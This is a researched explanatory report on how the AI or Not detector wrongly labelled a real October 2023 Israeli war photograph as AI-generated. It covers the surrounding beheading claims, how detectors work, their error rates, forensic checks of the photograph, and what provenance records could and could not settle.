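# The AI or Not detector's false verdict on an Israeli war photograph, October 2023

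## What happened in October 2023

In October 2023 a free website called AI or Not labelled a real photograph from the war between Israel and Hamas as AI-generated. The photograph showed a small, charred body. The Israeli Prime Minister's Office had published it on 12 October, with two others, as evidence that Hamas had murdered and burned babies. Critics of Israel posted a screenshot of the website's verdict as proof that the picture was fake, and the screenshot reached millions of people. The verdict was wrong. Specialists who examined the photograph found no sign that AI had made it, and the company behind the website later changed its result to "inconclusive".

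A photograph is authentic if a camera made it, rather than an image generator. The caption claim is what the accompanying text says about who the dead person is, where and when they died, and who killed them. A photograph can be authentic even if its caption claim is false. AI or Not gave an opinion only on authenticity, but many people who shared its verdict treated it as a judgment on the caption claim too.

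### The beheading claim, 10 to 12 October

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian militant group that governed Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel. The attackers killed about 1,200 people, most of them civilians, and took about 250 hostages into Gaza. Israel responded by bombing Gaza. Three days after the attack, the Israeli army let journalists into Kfar Aza, one of the kibbutzim (small communal villages) that Hamas had overrun. That visit led to a story about beheaded babies.

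Swann (2023), in *How politicians, media outlets amplified uncorroborated report of beheaded babies*, traced the story for the fact-checking site PolitiFact to Nicole Zedeck, a reporter for the Israeli channel i24 News. Zedeck said on air that soldiers had described finding babies with their heads cut off, then wrote on X (formerly Twitter) that a commander had told her the same. Thirty-five minutes later she posted that soldiers believed "40 babies/children were killed". Social media users merged the two posts into a claim of 40 beheadings, which she had never reported. Among the other journalists at Kfar Aza, Oren Ziv of +972 Magazine saw no evidence of beheaded babies and heard nothing about them from the army's commanders, and Samuel Forey of *Le Monde* wrote that no one had mentioned beheadings to him.

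Officials took up the story on 11 October. Tal Heinrich, a spokeswoman for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, told CNN that babies and toddlers at Kfar Aza had been found with their "heads decapitated". The same day, President Joe Biden told a meeting of Jewish community leaders in Washington that he had never thought he would "have confirmed pictures of terrorists beheading children". The White House later explained that neither Biden nor his aides had seen such pictures or received confirmed reports of beheadings, and that he had been referring to press reports and statements by Israeli officials. Hamas denied the beheadings and, in the same statement, falsely denied attacking women.

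By the next morning the Israeli government was also backing away from the claim that babies had been beheaded. *Israeli official says government cannot confirm babies were beheaded in Hamas attack* (Chance and Berlinger, 2023) quoted an official who said that Hamas had beheaded people but that the government could not confirm whether the victims were "men or women, soldiers or civilians, adults or children". CNN had searched hundreds of hours of online footage and sent reporters to Kfar Aza, but found nothing to confirm the claim about children. Meanwhile, however, an army spokesman, Jonathan Conricus, had expressed "relative confidence" that babies had been beheaded at a different kibbutz, Be'eri. No evidence ever supported this. By April 2024 the Israeli government press office had acknowledged that no babies were beheaded at Kfar Aza or any other kibbutz.

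This story helps explain why the photographs came out when they did and why so many people were suspicious of them. On the morning of 12 October, another army spokesman, Nir Dinar, was still telling CNN that "the dignity of the dead" kept the army from describing how the bodies looked. Netanyahu's office published pictures of bodies that same day. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GAI)*, an analysis by the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, describes the release as a reply to critics who were by then accusing the government of propaganda. Those critics had some reason for distrust, because the same office had just endorsed an atrocity story that it could not support. That was a reason to be careful about the claim in the caption, but it was not evidence that an image generator had made the pictures.

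The claim that the photograph was AI-generated was easy to believe in 2023. Programs such as Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion let anyone make photorealistic images by typing a description, and earlier that year many people had mistaken a Midjourney picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket for a real photograph.

### The photographs and the screenshot, 12 October

On Thursday 12 October, Netanyahu showed a set of photographs to US Secretary of State Antony Blinken, who was visiting Israel. The Prime Minister's Office then posted three of them on X. The Daily Wire's *Ben Shapiro Exposes, Rejects Absurd Claim That Photo Of Slaughtered Israeli Baby* quotes the post, which called them "horrifying photos of babies murdered and burned by the Hamas monsters" and ended "Hamas is ISIS". Israel's official X account also posted the pictures.

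Accounts of the three pictures differ slightly. *Israeli official says government cannot confirm babies were beheaded in Hamas attack*, CNN's later version of its story by Chance, Greene and Berlinger, describes two babies burned beyond recognition and a third infant's bloodstained body. *AI Images Detectors Are Being Used to Discredit the Real Horrors*, published by Emanuel Maiberg on the technology news site 404 Media on 14 October, treats the two pictures of burned remains as two angles on a single body. As Swann noted, none of the three pictures showed a beheading, so even at face value they did not support the beheading story that had been circulating since Tuesday.

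American officials accepted the pictures on trust. Blinken told reporters that he had seen documentation of "an infant riddled with bullets, soldiers beheaded, young people burned alive". When journalists asked John Kirby, the spokesman for the White House National Security Council, whether the images were authentic, he replied that validating them was not his government's business. He said that they came from the prime minister of Israel and that "we have no reason to doubt their authenticity". He did not claim that anyone in Washington had examined the files.

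The rest happened within hours. CNN's story, as updated at 10:15 a.m. New York time, does not mention the release, but the later version does. This dates the release only roughly, since a newsroom may take a while to report it, but it fits 404 Media's account, in which Ben Shapiro posted on Thursday morning and Jackson Hinkle posted that afternoon.

Shapiro, a conservative American commentator and co-founder of the news site The Daily Wire, posted one of the pictures of burned remains. His post, as quoted in MEAWW's *Ben Shapiro slammed for blaming Hamas for 'burnt baby' in posted photo* (2023), opened with "You wanted pictorial proof of dead Jewish babies? Here it is". He then called the people who had asked for proof "pathetic Jew-haters" and blamed Hamas for all bloodshed in Gaza. A great many readers saw the picture with this caption, which was far more combative than the first.

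Hinkle, a commentator who calls himself a "MAGA communist" and who had more than half a million followers on X, answered with side-by-side screenshots of Shapiro's post and of AI or Not, which showed the photograph with the verdict "generated by AI". Hinkle wrote that the picture Shapiro had "tried to pass off" as a baby's corpse was "an AI-generated fake image". He offered no other evidence. One post with the AI or Not screenshot drew more than 21 million views before it came down, according to *A.I. Muddies Israel-Hamas War in Unexpected Way*, an article in *The New York Times* (Hsu and Thompson, 2023). For a time, Shapiro's post carried a correction that repeated the error, written by users through X's Community Notes system. By 14 October, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan had produced a picture of a puppy that was supposed to be the "original".

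### What AI or Not was

AI or Not was a free web page where anyone could upload a picture and get a verdict on whether AI had generated it. *Testing AI or Not* (2023), published on 11 September by the open-source investigation group Bellingcat, names the tool's maker as Optic, an American company founded by Andrey Doronichev, a former product director at Google. Optic had trained the tool on images from DALL-E, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion, face-generating programs and generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator. The tool was well known among AI detectors, and *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* had both covered it. Its website warned users that it was a free research preview and "may produce inaccurate results".

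AI or Not is an AI image detector. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told 404 Media that developers build most such tools by training an AI system on a large number of pictures known to be real and a large number known to be AI-generated, until it can tell the two groups apart. When a user uploads a new picture, the system estimates which group it resembles more. This process does not include finding out who took the picture or where, or comparing it with other pictures of the same scene. Farid called these tools "black boxes" because their developers cannot easily say which features of a picture led to a given result.

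A detector's output is therefore an estimate, and the way a website displays it can hide how weak it is. 404 Media ran a real *New York Times* photograph of a Palestinian journalist killed in Gaza through a different detector, hosted on the site Hugging Face, and got a score of 52 percent likely to be artificial. That score is close to chance, but a site that showed only a label for any score above 50 percent would have labeled the photograph AI-generated.

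AI or Not's verdict on the photograph that Shapiro posted was a false positive, meaning that the tool labelled a real picture as AI-generated. A false positive gives people a reason to dismiss real evidence, while a false negative, in which the tool passes an AI-generated picture as real, lets a fake through as evidence. Bellingcat had already recorded several false positives from AI or Not in its September test.

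### The reporting, and the company's answer

Maiberg's article of 14 October was the first substantial check on the verdict. 404 Media uploaded the photograph to AI or Not again and got the same answer as Hinkle, so his screenshot accurately showed the tool's output. But four other detectors rated the picture as real, and Farid, whom Maiberg asked to examine it, found no sign of AI. AI or Not classed the other two photographs from the Israeli post as real.

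Two days later the fact-checking site Check Your Fact rated the AI claim "False". Atienza (2023), in *Post Falsely Claim Image Of Burned Israeli Child Are AI Generated*, traced the picture to the Prime Minister's Office and also looked for signs of alteration, but found none. On 19 October Poynter (2023), the American journalism institute that houses PolitiFact, published a piece by Alex Mahadevan that discussed the mistake in the context of the war's other misinformation. Mahadevan wrote that most of what fact-checkers were debunking was real footage from other places or earlier years, and that AI-generated pictures played a small part.

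The article by Hsu and Thompson followed on 28 October and was updated two days later. It contains the fullest account of the company's response. The ADL analysis has no date but refers to the White House's executive order on AI of 30 October, so it is probably the latest of the five. Its researchers repeated the test with two copies of the photograph. The detector classified the copy from the Prime Minister's account as AI-generated and a copy found through Google's image search as human-made. The analysis wrongly places Biden's remark about beheaded children in an address to the nation, when he made it at the meeting with Jewish leaders.

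Optic did not immediately answer Maiberg's request for comment, and the tool was still returning the wrong verdict when he tested it. The correction seems to have come within the next two weeks. Hsu and Thompson report that the company announced on X that the proper result was "inconclusive", attributing this to compression and to alterations made to hide identifying details in the picture. It also said that it had refined the detector. The company thus withdrew its claim that AI had made the picture but did not confirm that the picture was a real photograph.

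By then the company went by the name of its product, AI or Not. Hsu and Thompson describe it as having six employees in the San Francisco Bay Area, with Anatoly Kvitnitsky as chief executive. Kvitnitsky told them that the company had asked itself, "are we causing more confusion, more chaos?" It decided to keep the service running and was working on a way to show users which parts of a picture had raised suspicion of AI.

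## Why the detector called a real photograph AI-generated

The company named two causes, compression and the hiding of identifying details, and either can mislead an AI image detector. The little evidence on this photograph fits the hidden details better than compression, but nobody outside the company has established the cause.

### From pixels to a verdict

Developers train a detector on pictures already labelled real or AI-generated. A training program runs the pictures in batches through a neural network, which turns the pixels of each one into a number between 0 (real) and 1 (AI-generated). After each batch, the program compares the numbers with the labels and adjusts the network slightly to reduce the error. After many thousands of adjustments, most AI-generated pictures score high and most real ones score low.

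The developers do not specify which features the network should use, so it can pick up any statistical difference between the two sets. Some of these differences do come from image generators. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues explain in *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) that generative adversarial networks leave grid-like patterns in an image because of the way they enlarge it during generation. Diffusion models, used by Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, leave different traces that vary more from one generator to the next. A detector trained on one generator's output may therefore miss another's. Siwei Lyu, who studies deepfake detection at the University at Buffalo, told the *Columbia Journalism Review* that detectors go out of date if their training data lacks newer types of image.

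Detectors usually turn a score into a verdict at a threshold of 50 percent. In *Organic or Diffused*, Ha, Passananti and colleagues (2024) tested AI or Not and other detectors on art. They considered a single cut-off too fragile, so they counted scores between 40 and 60 percent as "not sure". About 4 percent of AI or Not's results fell in that range. The technology site Gizmodo reported in 2023 that the tool displayed a percentage, but the published accounts of the war photograph give only the label, so its score could have been 51 percent or 99 percent.

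Raising the threshold for calling an image AI-generated reduces false positives but makes a detector miss more AI-generated images. *SynCred-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI or Not on 600 AI-generated images of notices, receipts, screenshots and similar material, and on 450 real ones. The detector caught 53.7 percent of the AI-generated images and wrongly flagged 6.7 percent of the real ones. When the researchers raised the threshold to bring false positives down to 5 percent or less, it caught 50.4 percent of the AI-generated images.

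Gizmodo reported a company claim that the tool correctly identified AI-generated images 96 percent of the time. That figure means little by itself, because a tool that labelled every picture AI-generated would score 100 percent on the same measure.

### How ordinary handling misleads a detector

Many detectors shrink every picture to a small fixed size, often 224 by 224 pixels, before analysing it. Shrinking blends neighbouring pixels, and Konstantinidou, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) warn in *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* that this can erase the fine traces a generator leaves. JPEG compression also discards fine detail to save space, and blurring removes it within the blurred area. A picture on social media may have gone through all three processes, some of them several times.

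Detectors can mistake AI-generated pictures for real ones. GIJN's *Spotting Deepfakes in an Election Year*, an explainer by two specialists at the human rights organisation WITNESS, describes tests from February 2024. Detectors recognised a well-known fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, but one of them rated it real after the testers cropped and enlarged part of it. More than half of a set of screenshots showing AI avatars also passed as real.

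A real photograph has no generator traces to lose, but resizing, compression and blurring leave traces of their own. Grommelt and colleagues cite research showing that these can closely resemble the traces of diffusion models. A blurred patch also lacks the fine noise that a camera sensor normally leaves across a picture. A network that has learned to associate missing noise with generators could treat the patch as evidence of AI generation, although nobody outside the company can check whether AI or Not's network did.

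Flaws in the training data also cause errors. In most of the data sets that Grommelt and colleagues examined, the real pictures were JPEG files and the AI-generated ones were PNG files, a format that discards no image data. A detector trained on such a set can learn to tell the two groups apart partly by signs of JPEG compression. To test this, the researchers ran uncompressed photographs of real faces through a detector trained on pictures from Midjourney. It classified 80 percent of them correctly, rising to 95 percent after light compression and 100 percent after heavy compression, which made the photographs more like the real pictures in the training set. Detectors also made more mistakes on real photographs whose dimensions were close to those of the AI-generated training images.

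The problem has persisted since that study. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) describes a detection method that seemed to work better on compressed files, an implausible result. About half of the apparent gain disappeared when all the pictures were compressed the same way.

Hany Farid, the forensics specialist whom 404 Media consulted, classed such problems as cases of out-of-domain images, meaning pictures that differ from a detector's training images in resolution, compression or subject. He estimated that automated tools were about 90 percent accurate "at their best" in 2023, and said they would make many more mistakes on out-of-domain images. A close-up of burned remains is an unusual subject for any training set. The company did not publish its training data, so any effect of the subject on this verdict is conjecture.

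Better training data helps detectors tell AI-generated pictures from real ones. Konstantinidou and colleagues collected 10,000 pictures, half of them real, from Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X. They measured how often a detector gave a random AI-generated picture a higher score than a random real one. One detector, trained on low-resolution research images, did so 80 percent of the time. After it was trained on pictures from the web instead, the figure rose to 92 percent.

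### The evidence on this photograph

In 404 Media's test, AI or Not did not flag the other two pictures from the Israeli post as AI-generated. According to 404 Media, one of them showed the same burned remains, so the subject alone cannot explain the error. X's processing of the files alone cannot explain it either, because all three pictures had been on X.

The verdict also varied between copies of the same photograph, as the ADL researchers found with the Prime Minister's version and the one from Google. James Klüg, a YouTuber, had also posted results in which the tool rated the picture as human-made. Since the scene was the same, a difference between the files must have changed the verdict, unless the company changed its detector between the ADL's two runs. The ADL researchers did not report the dimensions or compression of either copy, or whether both had the same blurring.

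The only test of the blurring comes from an X user. In a Community Note preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023), the user wrote that AI or Not had flagged the picture but rated it human-made "when the blurred-out label was removed". The note was already in circulation on 13 October, the day after the photographs came out and well before the company's explanation appeared in the press. The test is useful but weak evidence. The user was anonymous and did not explain how they had removed the label. Cropping it out would have changed the picture's dimensions, and saving the result as a new JPEG would have changed its compression. The blur may have caused the false positive, as the user concluded, but the test did not isolate its effect.

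Hsu and Thompson reported that the company named both causes but did not say how much each contributed. By then the company had refined the detector, which made the original error harder to reproduce. As early as 16 October, *Aljazeera Fake News Investigation*, a blog post by the security company Adversa AI, reported that the tool rated the photograph as not AI-generated, though Adversa may have used a different copy.

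No one has independently established why the detector got the photograph wrong. Someone with the unblurred original and the October 2023 version of the detector could find out by blurring the label in one copy, compressing another, doing both to a third, and comparing the scores, but no such test has been published.

### The company's explanation against earlier tests

Compression alone is an unconvincing explanation for the false verdict. When Bellingcat tested AI or Not on a range of pictures a month earlier, the tool identified all 100 Midjourney images as AI-generated in their original form. Bellingcat then compressed ten of them from between 1.2 and 2.2 megabytes to between 300 and 500 kilobytes, and the tool rated seven of the ten as real, including every photorealistic one. Compression had pushed the verdicts towards "real", the opposite of the October error.

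In Bellingcat's tests, the tool correctly classified six of seven compressed real photographs and gave an inconclusive result for the seventh. It wrongly flagged two of three compressed paintings as AI-generated, so compression could sometimes produce a false positive. These results make the company's explanation less likely, but the samples are too small to rule it out.

Bellingcat tested the tool on 20 ordinary photographs by one of its contributors, and the tool got all of them right. But when Bellingcat submitted 20 photographs from a *Canadian Geographic* competition, the tool labelled six AI-generated and gave no verdict on a seventh. The six were mostly sharp and detailed, with striking colours, and some had unusual lighting. The tool could therefore mislabel a real photograph even without heavy compression.

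Ha and colleagues found the same bias toward calling images AI-generated in a larger test. AI or Not missed only about 1 percent of 350 AI-generated images but wrongly flagged 24 percent of 280 human artworks, a set that included photographs. Severe JPEG compression reduced the share of AI-generated images it caught only from 98.9 to 98.0 percent. That result conflicts with Bellingcat's, perhaps because the detector's maker had updated it between the two tests. Ha and colleagues did not compress the human artworks, so they could not measure whether compression added to the false positives.

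Bellingcat's trial is less informative about the blurred label. It placed prominent watermarks on ten AI-generated images, and the tool still identified all ten as AI-generated. This does not rule out the blur as a cause of the false verdict, because a visible watermark is not a blurred patch, and Bellingcat did not try watermarks on real photographs. Other detectors are affected by what surrounds or covers a picture. In *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 126 AI-generated images both as they had circulated, for instance inside a social media post, and with the surroundings cropped away. One detector identified 12 percent of the images as they had circulated and 35 percent after cropping.

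A combination of causes seems most plausible. The photograph's unusual subject may have put it close to the detector's threshold for calling an image AI-generated, and the blurred label, perhaps along with compression or resizing, may then have pushed one copy over that threshold. This would explain why near-identical pictures got different verdicts, but it is a guess.

### Detectors in 2026

In late April and early May 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, ran a small audit of five detectors, including AI or Not (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026, *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*). It took 15 authentic pictures of the war between the United States and Iran from credible sources such as Reuters and the Associated Press, and used AI tools to make two altered versions of each. One version had better lighting and a blurred background,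 and the other had a change that altered its meaning, such as added smoke over a nuclear facility. NewsGuard counted a score of 50 percent or more as an "AI" verdict.

| Tool | Authentic pictures flagged | Lightly edited versions flagged | Heavily edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 (40%) | 93% | 80% |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 (20%) | 80% | 93% |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 (7%) | 87% | 100% |
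| Hive | 0 of 15 | 27% | 73% |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 27% | 33% |

Together the tools wrongly flagged 13.33 percent of the authentic pictures. Hive and Sightengine flagged none of them, but were the worst at catching the heavily edited versions. The article gives Hive's detection rate for those versions as both 73 percent and nine of 15, which is 60 percent. The tools disagreed on 35 of the 45 pictures.

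The lightly edited versions are hard to classify because they began as real photographs and still showed the same event, but an AI tool had altered them. ScamAI's co-founder, Dennis Ng, told NewsGuard that his company's model would classify a real image with an AI filter as manipulated. AI or Not labeled 87 percent of these pictures "AI-generated," and a reader who sees only that label is likely to conclude that the event never happened.

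Fifteen pictures is a very small sample. A tool that wrongly flags one real picture in ten would still get all 15 right about a fifth of the time, so Hive's clean record does not show that it never makes this mistake. It had flagged an authentic video of Netanyahu in a café during the same war. Yang and colleagues used a larger set, the 450 real documents and screenshots, of which Hive wrongly flagged 0.9 percent and Sightengine 5.6 percent. AI or Not wrongly flagged 6.7 percent, which happens to match its one in 15 in the NewsGuard audit, although the pictures were of a different kind.

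Yu and colleagues tested other detectors on 638 real photographs and 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images, which they had found by following news reports, fact-checks and social media posts. On average, ten specialised visual detectors wrongly flagged 11.6 percent of the photographs, with individual rates from 1.7 to 26.5 percent, and caught only 27.6 percent of the AI images. General-purpose AI models that can read images did better, on average wrongly flagging 5.6 percent of the photographs and catching 51.9 percent of the AI images. Some of them used information about the event, which a detector that analyses only pixels cannot do.

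### What an "AI" verdict is worth

The chance that an "AI-generated" verdict is right depends both on how often the tool wrongly flags real pictures and on the base rate, the share of AI-generated pictures among all those being checked. A tool that wrongly flags one real picture in 15 therefore does not necessarily have a 14 in 15 chance of being right when it labels a war picture AI-generated.

If 50 of 1,000 war pictures are AI-generated and the tool catches all 50, which is a generous assumption, it will also flag one in 15 of the 950 real pictures, or about 63. Of its 113 "AI" verdicts, 50 are right, or about 44 percent. If only 10 of the 1,000 pictures are AI-generated, the tool flags those 10 along with 66 real ones, and only about 13 percent of its "AI" verdicts are right.

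In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of AI-generated pictures that the tool catches and *f* its false-positive rate, then the share of "AI" verdicts that are right is

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

If 5 percent of the pictures checked are AI-generated and a detector matches the average results of the visual detectors that Yu and colleagues tested, a picture it flags has about an 11 percent chance of being AI-generated. If the detector instead catches every AI-generated picture and wrongly flags 0.9 percent of real ones, that chance is about 85 percent.

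Nobody knows the base rate of AI fakes for October 2023, but Hsu and Thompson reported that disinformation researchers had found relatively few in the war's first weeks. The pictures people check are probably more suspicious than average, which would raise the rate among them. But people also check pictures because they dislike what the pictures appear to prove, which doesn't make those pictures more likely to be AI-generated.

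These figures assume one tool and one attempt. Dozens of detectors are available online, and a person who wants to discredit a picture can try several and post the one result that suits them. In NewsGuard's audit the five tools rated 60, 80, 93.3, 100 and 100 percent of the authentic pictures as real. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them flags a given real photograph is

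1 − (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.933 × 1 × 1) ≈ 0.55, or 55 percent.

The tools' errors are probably not independent, since a picture that confuses one tool may well confuse another. Even if the errors overlapped as much as possible, 40 percent of real photographs would get an "AI" verdict from at least one tool. With no overlap, the figure would be 67 percent. Accepting an "AI" verdict only when at least three of the five tools agreed would wrongly reject about 0.5 percent of real photographs if the errors were independent, and at most 6.7 percent if they were not.

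## How the photograph was checked, and what the checks could not show

The best evidence that a camera made the photograph comes from Hany Farid, a forensic specialist who examined it for 404 Media in October 2023. He looked for the mistakes that image generators usually made at the time and found none. Fact-checkers then reached the same conclusion using automated detectors that disagreed with AI or Not, but those results are weaker evidence. These checks tested only whether the photograph was authentic. Testing the caption's claim needed a different kind of evidence, little of which is public.

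### Farid's examination

Farid examined the objects around the body. Generators in 2023 had trouble with straight lines and rigid, regular shapes. 404 Media pointed to an AI-generated picture in which the twin towers bent and the knobs in an aircraft cockpit blurred together. In the war photograph, a table leg and a screw both looked right, which Farid said "doesn't typically happen with AI generators".

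The shadows were also consistent with one another. A light above the scene cast them from a man's fingers, a white sheet and what appears to be a gurney. Checking shadows can be a strict test, because a line drawn from a point on a shadow through the matching point on the object must lead back to the light. When there is only one light, all such lines in a photograph should meet at a single point or run parallel. A generator that reproduces the look of shadows without calculating the path of the light can easily get this wrong. 404 Media does not say whether Farid drew the lines or judged by eye.

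Farid concluded that the picture was "not even partially AI generated", which also excludes the possibility that someone used AI to add a body to a real photograph of a room. The consistent shadows and the absence of the usual artifacts are better evidence against that kind of fake than the correct table leg, which could have been part of the real photograph.

He also ran the picture through his own classifiers, which rated it real, but he did not treat that as decisive. He told 404 Media that classifiers are "just one part of the toolkit" and that an examiner has to reason about the whole image.

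Finding no mistakes in a picture is stronger evidence that it is real if generators make mistakes often. Suppose, for illustration, that a 2023 generator got every line and shadow right in a scene like this once in 20 attempts, and that real photographs always have them right. Finding no mistakes would then multiply the odds that the picture was real by 20. If a newer generator gets such a scene right half the time, the same finding only doubles the odds. A faker can also make a hundred pictures and publish the best one, which weakens the test further.

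Several familiar signs of AI generation no longer work. GIJN's *AI Detection Reporting Guide*, written for journalists, says that by 2025 the leading generators drew hands correctly, and that garbled lettering and misshapen faces were much rarer. Its author watched an experienced fact-checker declare an AI-generated picture authentic because a hand had five fingers. The guide still recommends checking perspective and shadows, arguing that generators' mistakes with three-dimensional space are harder to fix. But its example of bad shadows comes from DALL-E 2, a 2022 system, so the example gives little idea of how often current generators make such mistakes.

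None of this undermines Farid's conclusion about the October photograph, because anyone faking it would have had to use a generator that existed by 12 October 2023. But a picture published in 2026 could pass the same examination and still be AI-generated.

### The other detectors

The four other detectors that 404 Media tried all rated the photograph as real. Atienza, writing for Check Your Fact, got the same result from Hive Moderation and from a detector on Hugging Face. Hugging Face hosts detectors from many developers, and his article does not specify which one he used.

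Six of these results contradicted AI or Not's, but agreement among detectors is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose four detectors performed at the average rates that Yu and colleagues measured for specialised tools in 2026, catching 27.6 percent of AI images and wrongly flagging 11.6 percent of real photographs. If their errors were independent, all four would pass a real photograph about 61 percent of the time (0.884⁴) and an AI-generated picture about 27 percent of the time (0.724⁴). A unanimous "real" would therefore only about double the odds that the picture was real. Detectors in 2023 may have done better against that year's generators, but 404 Media did not name its four or give their error rates.

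If most tools labelled the photograph "AI", that result would be just as doubtful, because the tools' errors are probably not independent. Farid said of the dozens of tools online that "half of them say real, half say fake". Hsu and Thompson describe tests by reporters at *The New York Times* in which image detectors sometimes accepted obvious AI images as real and sometimes flagged real photographs.

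Atienza also used WeVerify, a plug-in for tracing a picture's origins and looking for signs of forgery, and found no sign that the photograph had been altered. Provereno, a Russian-language fact-checking outlet based in Estonia, agreed. These results are hard to reconcile with AI or Not's statement that the picture had been altered to hide identifying details. The fact-checkers may have meant only that they found no deceptive changes, or they may have examined a copy without the blur. If they used the blurred copy and the software missed a visible edit, its failure to find others is weak evidence that there were none.

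Atienza noted that South First Responders, a Telegram channel run by Israeli emergency workers, had published other images of burned civilians, including one that appeared to show a young child. Reuters and *The Wall Street Journal* had both used the channel's material. With real pictures of burned bodies available, the Israeli government had little need to generate one. This circumstantial evidence makes fabrication less likely, but it does not prove that this file is authentic.

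Hsu and Thompson reported that several AI specialists had concluded that the technology was "probably not involved". That wording is fair. Farid's reasoning was strong and nobody has produced good evidence against it, but no outside examiner is known to have seen the camera's original file.

### What the caption claimed

The Prime Minister's Office said that the remains were a baby's, that the baby had been murdered and burned, and that Hamas was responsible. Farid's examination could not confirm any of this. He told 404 Media that he did not know what the picture showed or when it was taken. "It's not obvious that's a person," he said, adding that a coroner would have to say what it was.

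The wider fact that attackers killed children on 7 October is well documented. The UN Commission of Inquiry's *Detailed findings on attacks carried out on and after 7 October 2023* (2024) cites Israeli sources for a toll of at least 809 civilians and 40 children. Human Rights Watch (2024) cites a count by the news agency AFP of 815 civilians, including 36 children. The Commission also investigated individual cases. At Kibbutz Nir Oz, according to reports it cites, militants shot through the door of the Siman Tov family's safe room and set the house on fire. The parents died of gunshot wounds, and their six-year-old twin daughters and younger son suffocated in the smoke. At Be'eri, militants firing through a safe-room door hit 15-year-old Carmel Bachar. His father then told them that only children were inside, but they continued the attack, and Carmel died from loss of blood. The Commission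 concluded that, in the cases it investigated, the attackers knew children were present and went ahead anyway.

But later inquiries found very few infants among the dead. In December 2023 the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* compared atrocity stories with information from the country's social security agency, the police and kibbutz leaders. It found that one baby had been identified among those killed, according to Middle East Eye's *Israeli personnel gave false information about 7 October attack crimes*. Attackers shot the baby, Mila Cohen, at Be'eri. Her mother was holding her at the time and survived, according to The Intercept's *Joe Biden Keeps Repeating His False Claim That He Saw Pictures* (2023), which gives Mila's age as nine months. *Haaretz*, as quoted by ZNetwork, gives it as ten months.

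*Le Monde*, which published its own inquiry in April 2024, also reported that a second infant, delivered after its mother had been shot, died soon afterwards. In Soroka Medical Center's *Neonatal care under fire* (2023), a nurse describes an emergency caesarean on 7 October for a woman with a gunshot wound, whose baby girl struggled to breathe. This may be the same case, but the nurse's account does not confirm it.

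*Haaretz* also found no evidence for Netanyahu's statement to Biden that Hamas had tied up, burned and executed dozens of children. But the newspaper wrote that most of the horror stories were real testimonies supported by a lot of evidence, and that the untrue ones helped people who deny the massacre. Arab News quotes this passage in *Haaretz exposes distortions of the truth by Israeli authorities about Hamas attacks*.

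Nobody has publicly established the identity, age or cause of death of the person in the photograph. The reports on the two infants do not link either of them to the photograph, and the Commission's account of the Siman Tov children does not mention it. Although a list of victims can disprove a claim about 40 dead babies at one kibbutz, it cannot identify the body in a particular photograph.

Judging the age of burned remains by eye is also unreliable. Haim Otmazgin, a leader of Zaka, the volunteer organisation that collected many of the dead, told AFP that when his colleagues find burned or decomposed bodies, "we can easily be mistaken and think the body is a child's". He was speaking generally, not about this photograph. The same AFP dispatch, published by Al-Monitor as *Israel social security data reveals true picture of Oct 7 deaths* (2023), reports that forensic doctors needed weeks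 to identify all the bodies. The Prime Minister's Office posted the pictures five days after the attack, without naming the dead or explaining how anyone had established their ages.

The caption's claim about who was responsible also needs its own evidence. AFP noted that the social security data does not separate people killed by Hamas from civilians killed by Israeli forces as they retook the area. According to testimonies, the army fired shells and rockets at inhabited places during that operation. A name on the list would therefore not prove who killed the person without a record of how they died, though this is no reason to think that Israeli fire killed the person in the photograph.

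### What would have settled the matter sooner

The camera's original file would have been the most useful evidence. It would have been free of blur and damage from repeated compression, so an examiner could have checked whether the camera's sensor noise was intact. Cameras also write capture data into the file, usually the date, time and model and sometimes the location. Anyone can edit that data with ordinary software, so it is much more convincing when a named photographer can also describe the scene and provide the frames taken before and after.

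Those records could establish where and when the photograph was taken, but only a forensic record could show whose body it was and how the person died. Specialists can estimate age from bones and teeth and identify remains by DNA. The UN Commission's methods illustrate what an outside investigation can do with pictures. Its investigators extracted data from files, matched landmarks with satellite images, and used shadows and weather to work out the time. An independent forensic pathologist also evaluated the images on several occasions.

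Israel refused to cooperate with the Commission and reportedly barred medical professionals from speaking to it. In November 2023 *The Washington Post*, as quoted by ZNetwork, noted that forensic records of the causes of death had not been released. Some may never have existed. When the Commission asked about sexual crimes, witnesses said the authorities had concentrated on identifying and burying the dead and had not preserved evidence for prosecutions.

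A newer approach is to attach a tamper-evident record of a picture's origin and edits to the file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, which Hsu and Thompson mention as one alternative to detectors. A camera that supports it calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if the image data changes, and puts it in a record with details such as the time of capture. The camera signs this record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can later recalculate the hash and check the signature against a certificate to see whether the picture has changed and which device or organisation signed the record. Compatible editing software adds a new signed entry describing any edits.

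This record is easy to lose, so its absence is no evidence that a picture is fake. Social media sites often remove attached data when they resize and compress an upload, and a screenshot is a new file that copies only what is on the screen. Much of the argument in October 2023 took place through screenshots, including the one that showed AI or Not's verdict. A watermark hidden in the pixels can help reconnect a copy with its record, but Hsu and Thompson report that two groups of researchers had found existing watermarks easy to remove or evade.

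Blurring is a harder problem because it changes the pixels, so the camera's signature no longer matches the published picture. The editor can sign a new entry saying that they blurred a label, but the public then has to trust the editor about what was underneath. In this case, the editor would have been a party to the war. Publishing the untouched file might have exposed a victim's name or the photographer's location. Snopes (2023) reported that Israeli authorities had already told journalists they were withholding photographic evidence to protect the privacy of the dead and their families.

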